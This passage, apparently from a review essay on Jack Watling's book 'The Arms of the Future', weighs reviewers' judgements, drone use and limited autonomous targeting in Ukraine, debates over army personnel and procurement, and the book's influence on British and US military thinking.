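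Robots reduce the number of people needed only if each supervisor oversees many weapons, which leaves little time to notice a mistake by any one of them. With two people overseeing a whole platoon's anti-tank missiles, several launchers might engage at once.

Watling's general test for trusting AI is whether a tool has a narrow purpose and produces a result that its user can judge, even if nobody understands how the tool reached it. The test suits a route planner, because the driver soon finds out whether the road was open. It suits target selection less well, because a mistake may become apparent only after the strike, and only if somebody inspects the wreckage.

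In Ukraine, machines rarely choose and attack targets by themselves. Sylvia's main example is Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that can in theory engage Russian drones autonomously. Ukrainian users rarely if ever switch this function on, and operators control the turrets remotely. Users describe the function as immature and largely ineffective for lack of good training data. Sylvia expects remote control to continue for some time, because Russia keeps changing its long-range drones and retraining the models is expensive and complicated.

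The turret should be one of the ethically easier cases for autonomous targeting, because its targets are uncrewed aircraft and the usual objection to a machine deciding to kill someone hardly applies. The obstacle is technical, and it does not rule out autonomous targeting elsewhere. The Brimstone missile already targets vehicles autonomously, which is a narrower task than telling apart a changing variety of drones in a crowded sky.

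### Whether drones reduce the need for soldiers

Watling returned to the question of personnel in a November 2026 RUSI paper with Robert Tollast on drones in the infantry battalion. They find that drones do not reduce the number of soldiers a battalion needs, contrary to some observers' claims that drones make soldiers so much deadlier and safer that fewer would be enough. Drones help a battalion to see, strike, survive and move, but they need operators, maintainers, supplies and protection. They also do not replace infantry, mortars, anti-tank weapons or skilled scouts. Watling and Tollast would shift much of a battalion's reconnaissance to drones while preserving snipers' and scouts' skills in concealment and observation. They would also add dedicated teams to intercept enemy drones.

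The retired US general David Petraeus draws a more radical lesson from the same war. According to *Episode 128*, a RUSI podcast from September 2026, uncrewed systems cause nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded at the front, and traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped. Petraeus wants a complete overhaul of doctrine, force structure, training, procurement and personnel, going far beyond the changes he oversaw during the surge of US troops in Iraq.

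His figure contrasts with the 80% of casualties that Watling attributed to artillery around the book's launch. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since Watling was speaking of casualties in Ukraine generally, but they suggest a large change within about three years. Watling said then that "the thing that's killing people is the artillery", which is no longer true for Russian soldiers at the front.

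The 90% figure partly reflects which weapons Ukraine had, and it does not show that drones can do the work of an army. Watling explains that Ukraine concentrated on drones after interruptions to American aid because it could make them itself. It now produces around eight million a year. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that they used first-person-view drones very inefficiently for lack of alternatives. An army with plenty of shells might sensibly choose a different mix of weapons. The figure also covers only casualties, and Watling and Tollast still regard infantry as decisive for taking and holding ground.

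Petraeus and Watling largely agree on procurement. Petraeus points out that Ukraine updates drone software every week and hardware every few weeks, faster than any Western procurement system. Bronk and Watling had described Ukrainian teams adapting within 48 hours at the most intense moments, while most NATO countries treated a modified drone as an aircraft that needed recertifying before it could fly. Petraeus also demands a new force structure, and Watling's book similarly criticises adding equipment to old formations.

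Petraeus differs from Watling and Tollast over what armies should give up. He expects people with a stake in legacy platforms to resist the change, while Watling and Tollast want to keep several of the older weapons. An army with a fixed budget cannot fully follow both.

Greater autonomy could weaken Watling's argument about personnel. A guest commentary published by RUSI argues that armies cannot use drones in real mass while every drone needs its own pilot. Each operator takes three to four weeks to train, and every extra drone adds another video feed and more decisions. The commentary also notes that some older types need 150 to 200 people each. Watling similarly writes that keeping one Reaper on patrol in the 2010s took up to 150 people, but he draws the opposite lesson. Many of them were analysts and technicians, whom the air force needed because the aircraft collected so much data.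 Automation later reduced their number, but it remained well above what earlier aerial reconnaissance had required.

Drones that coordinate among themselves would take less work to control, but Bronk and Watling warn that they are expensive. Each drone in a swarm needs its own sensors, a jam-resistant data link and a capable computer, so the same budget buys fewer drones. Swarming may also save few people. Bronk and Watling's proposed strike platoon has twelve people in four vehicles, launching 24 drones. Each vehicle has a driver, a communicator and one operator for its six drones. If a single operator could control all 24, the platoon would still need nine people.

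## How reviewers judged the book

Most reviewers of *The Arms of the Future* work on defence, and most liked the book. Hoffman is a former US Marine infantryman, Huminski runs national security programmes at the Center for the Study of the Presidency & Congress, and Smith was writing for the Australian Army's journal. Journal reviews other than Smith's are hard to find, as are hostile reviews of any kind. The people with the most reason to attack the book, such as tank officers or historians who doubt that technology has changed war so much, seem not to have done so at length.

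The endorsements are even less independent. RUSI's page for the book includes praise from Rob Johnson, who directs a Ministry of Defence office that challenges the department's thinking, and from the sociologist Anthony King, whose ideas about command Watling adopts.

### Detail, fieldwork and design from the bottom up

Reviewers agree most about the evidence. In *Imagining the Future of Landpower* (2023), the Modern War Institute review, Hoffman argues that only experiments or combat can separate fact from fiction about new weapons, and counts Watling's use of both as a strength. Huminski likes that Watling designs small units first and then builds larger formations from them, because a design imposed from above would fit the conditions of battle less well. An entry in RUSI's *The 2023 War On The Rocks Holiday Reading List* calls the book "concise but rich" and praises the same bottom-up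 method. RUSI reproduces the entry without naming its author, but the wording is so close to Hoffman's that he may have written it.

Reviewers found Watling's account of the problem less original. Hoffman sees little difference between Watling's future battlefield and the one the US Army had already forecast, except that the Army included climate change. The Rocky Mountain Navy blog points out that John Antal, another writer on future war, had already described the transparent battlefield. If they are right, the book's originality lies mainly in its proposed force. Reviewers describe that force more than they test it, and none works out whether Watling's assault battalion would beat an ordinary one of the same cost. Hoffman does call for "objective and urgent testing" and suggests starting with Watling's ideas.

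Reviewers also differ over how radical Watling is. Hoffman presents him as an opponent of slow, evolutionary change, while Huminski finds his picture "less revolutionary, and more evolutionary". King thinks the twentieth-century doctrine of manoeuvre may now be obsolete, but Hoffman says Watling rejects the idea that manoeuvre is dead. These readings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Watling keeps tanks, guns, infantry and engineers but changes how an army groups them and when it brings them together. A reader can therefore see continuity in the equipment and upheaval in the brigade.

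Hoffman also compares Watling's views on armour to those of the Israeli scholar Azar Gat, who favours fighting vehicles of around thirty tons with active protection. But Watling's assault platoon has tanks of up to 54 tons, so he agrees with Gat more about making vehicles lighter than about how light they should be.

### Special forces, irregular war and Gaza

Hoffman's warning about special forces and irregular war matters less if, as Huminski thinks, the book's narrow focus is "a decisive strength". That is a fair defence of a book about close combat between armies, and the book includes at least some discussion of smaller wars. Jonathan Jeckell, a reader who reviewed it on Goodreads, mentions a passage in the conclusion on peacekeeping and on working with partners against groups like Islamic State. Jeckell worries that authoritarian governments can use the same technology and methods to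 control their own people.

Ahmad makes a different complaint. He wants more on how special forces support land operations. The book's narrow focus does not justify this gap, because special forces do this in conventional wars too, for example by finding targets behind enemy lines. Watling's manoeuvre troops would do some of this work, since their job includes destroying enemy sensors, but a fuller design would still have to divide the tasks between them and special forces.

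Ahmad also regrets that the book does not cover the fighting in Gaza or the trouble that Hamas gave Israel's older weapons. The book came out on 5 October 2023, two days before the Hamas attack that began the war. Ahmad accepts that Watling could hardly have covered it and asks for a new edition. Hoffman thinks the chapter on cities is the best in the book and expected the fighting in Gaza to add to it.

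Gaza would be a good test of Watling's urban assault battalion, but a weaker test of whether a brigade can gather unseen, because Hamas had neither the radars nor the accurate long-range artillery that make gathering so dangerous.

### Designing from a clean sheet

Huminski credits Watling with recognising that real armies cannot start from nothing as he did. Huminski cites Force Design 2030, the reorganisation in which the US Marine Corps gave up its tanks, as an example of how painful reform becomes once politics is involved.

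Watling proposes five priorities, from networks to layered defence. Together they would let an army find targets, pass on their locations and hit them, while protecting itself and preparing to fight in cities. Khan adds that Watling wants more experiments and training.

The list is practical because an army could start on all five items without disbanding a regiment. That also means a general could buy the sensors and networks, attach them to the existing brigades and report good progress without creating the new structure that Watling says armies need.

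Jeckell defends something close to that approach. He calls Watling's account of US Army modernisation unfair because the Army upgraded some systems early to catch up with current threats while it was still working out new doctrine and organisation. His defence depends on the Army following through on the new doctrine and organisation.

Watling and Colonel Chris Coton, who worked on future concepts at British Army headquarters, discussed in an article why a redesign often doesn't happen. It appeared in CHACR's *The British Army Review* (2023), an official Army publication, at about the same time as the book. Their example is a long argument among British gunners about whether to buy wheeled or tracked guns. The better choice depends on where the army will fight, and since Britain cannot predict that, the answer is always "both", even when there is not enough money for both. Keeping every option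 open in this way uses up the money that a redesign would need.

They also show how slow a successful reform can be. US officers began developing AirLand Battle, a doctrine for fighting the Soviet army, from studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The US Army adopted it in 1982, but most of the equipment it needed was not in service until 1990. Meanwhile, units practised the new way of fighting with their old equipment, much as German crews had rehearsed armoured tactics by pushing model carts. These examples are a better reply to the clean-sheet objection than the five priorities, because they show that an army can begin changing how it fights before it can afford the new force.

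### Command and readability

Hoffman's main reservation about the design is that command, which has no system of its own, "should be developed further". Hoffman describes the fires and support systems as each including command elements, so Watling has distributed command rather than omitted it. In an attack, however, jammers, guns and assault troops from different systems all have to act within the same short period, and somebody has to decide when it begins. Sharing decisions more widely makes a force harder to decapitate, but it does not settle who gives that order or what happens if one of the systems is late.

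Smith and Khan disagree about whether ordinary readers can follow the book. Smith calls accessibility one of its greatest strengths and recommends it to non-experts. Khan warns that the technical parts may be hard for anyone without a military background, and Huminski says much the same about the detailed descriptions of units. The Rocky Mountain Navy blogger found the book "highly readable", but he already knew the jargon. On Goodreads, 43 readers gave it an average of about four stars out of five. Several of them call it technical, and one complains of "Military Standard English".

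Khan and Huminski are probably right about lay readers. Smith is judging on those readers' behalf, and clear sentences can only partly help them follow a discussion of how many companies a battle group needs. A newcomer would find the first part of the book, on how sensors and weapons have changed the battlefield, easier than the second, on force design.

### Is Watling a technophile?

The Rocky Mountain Navy blogger recommends the book but says that Watling "does come across as a technophile", perhaps with some blind spots. The blogger was reading it during the first 72 hours of Ukraine's Kursk offensive, when Mick Ryan and others were criticizing the idea of a transparent battlefield. Smith, by contrast, calls Watling "neither a technophile nor a Luddite" and says he warns against relying too much on technology. Ahmad also credits Watling with showing that technology alone cannot solve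 an army's problems.

The book supports Smith. Watling opens by criticising techno-thrillers, treats drones as one tool among many, and keeps guns and tanks in his force. He also thinks that cities will still require large numbers of soldiers. One commenter under the blog post took the book's message to be that there is "no gimmicky substitute for a large, deep army".

The blogger does have a point about emphasis. He says the balance between technology and people is still undecided, while Watling's argument starts from sensors, ranges and accuracy. Watling is sceptical of gadgets, but he may still explain too much of war by its equipment. At Kursk, for example, Russian commanders ignored the warnings they had, which nobody could have predicted from a radar's range.

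### Garicano's comparison with Guderian

Garicano reviewed the book with three years' hindsight and gives it the highest praise. He compares it to *Achtung – Panzer!*, in which the German officer Heinz Guderian argued in 1937 that tanks should fight in concentrated formations, coordinated by radio, and break through to fight behind enemy lines. In 1940 Guderian led a tank corps through the French defences and helped trap almost two million Allied soldiers. Garicano thinks Watling "may have written another book like that", because the war in Ukraine has developed as Watling predicted.

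The comparison is generous to Watling in two ways. Guderian wrote in peacetime about a future war, whereas Watling had been studying the war in Ukraine for well over a year when his book appeared. Predicting the course of a war is difficult, but easier than predicting the next one. Guderian also tested his remedy with a corps, and it worked spectacularly. Watling's has had only small trials, by Ukrainian units that developed their methods in combat and may owe little to his book. Garicano himself warns that such attacks will work only while the attackers can keep blinding the enemy, and that better sensors may eventually prevent this.

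Watling has reason to be wary of the compliment, because in their 2023 article he and Coton criticise histories of military reform that credit one clear-sighted figure with a rational plan. They argue that these histories work backwards from the successful result and leave out how long and messy the process was.

### Influence on armies

Hoffman wrote in December 2023 that Watling's ideas were "already influencing European military thinking", particularly the British Army's plans to fight in a more dispersed and lethal way. He gave no evidence for this, but there is some evidence that Watling's earlier work had this kind of influence.

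The British Army's new Land Operating Concept, which describes how the Army expects to fight in the coming decade, took more than 18 months to write. The defence ministry endorsed it in June 2023, four months before Bloomsbury published the book. Major General James Bowder, who was in charge of planning the future army, introduced the concept in the same issue of *The British Army Review*. He refers readers to *The Future of Fires*, a paper Watling wrote for RUSI in 2019, to explain how precise weapons and better sensors have changed the battlefield. Coton and Watling add that the Army enlisted RUSI and other think tanks to help with the project and win support for it.

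Much of Bowder's article closely matches Watling's book. Bowder expects towns to be the main objectives and open countryside to be especially dangerous, and he wants the Army to survive by attacking the enemy's sensors. But he would prefer to win with long-range strikes wherever possible, using close combat mainly to make the enemy reveal targets, whereas in the attacks Watling describes, the strikes come first so that assault troops can take a position.

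The record therefore shows that Watling's earlier research fed into the Army's thinking and that he worked alongside its planners, but not that the book changed anything. Because people on both sides had exchanged ideas for years, the Army may also have influenced Watling.

In the United States, the evidence consists of reading lists. The U.S. Navy recommends the book in a description that closely follows Johnson's endorsement. The U.S. Marine Corps added it to its list in December 2025, and *Commandant's 2026 Reading List Unveiled* (2025) places it in the innovation category. In a Compass Points interview in *Marine Brain Power*, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, named it among the "relatively new and important books" on the new list. He had strongly criticised the previous list. Marines should aim to finish at least five titles a year but can choose which ones, according to the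 U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to the Commandant's Professional Reading List for Fiscal Year 26*.
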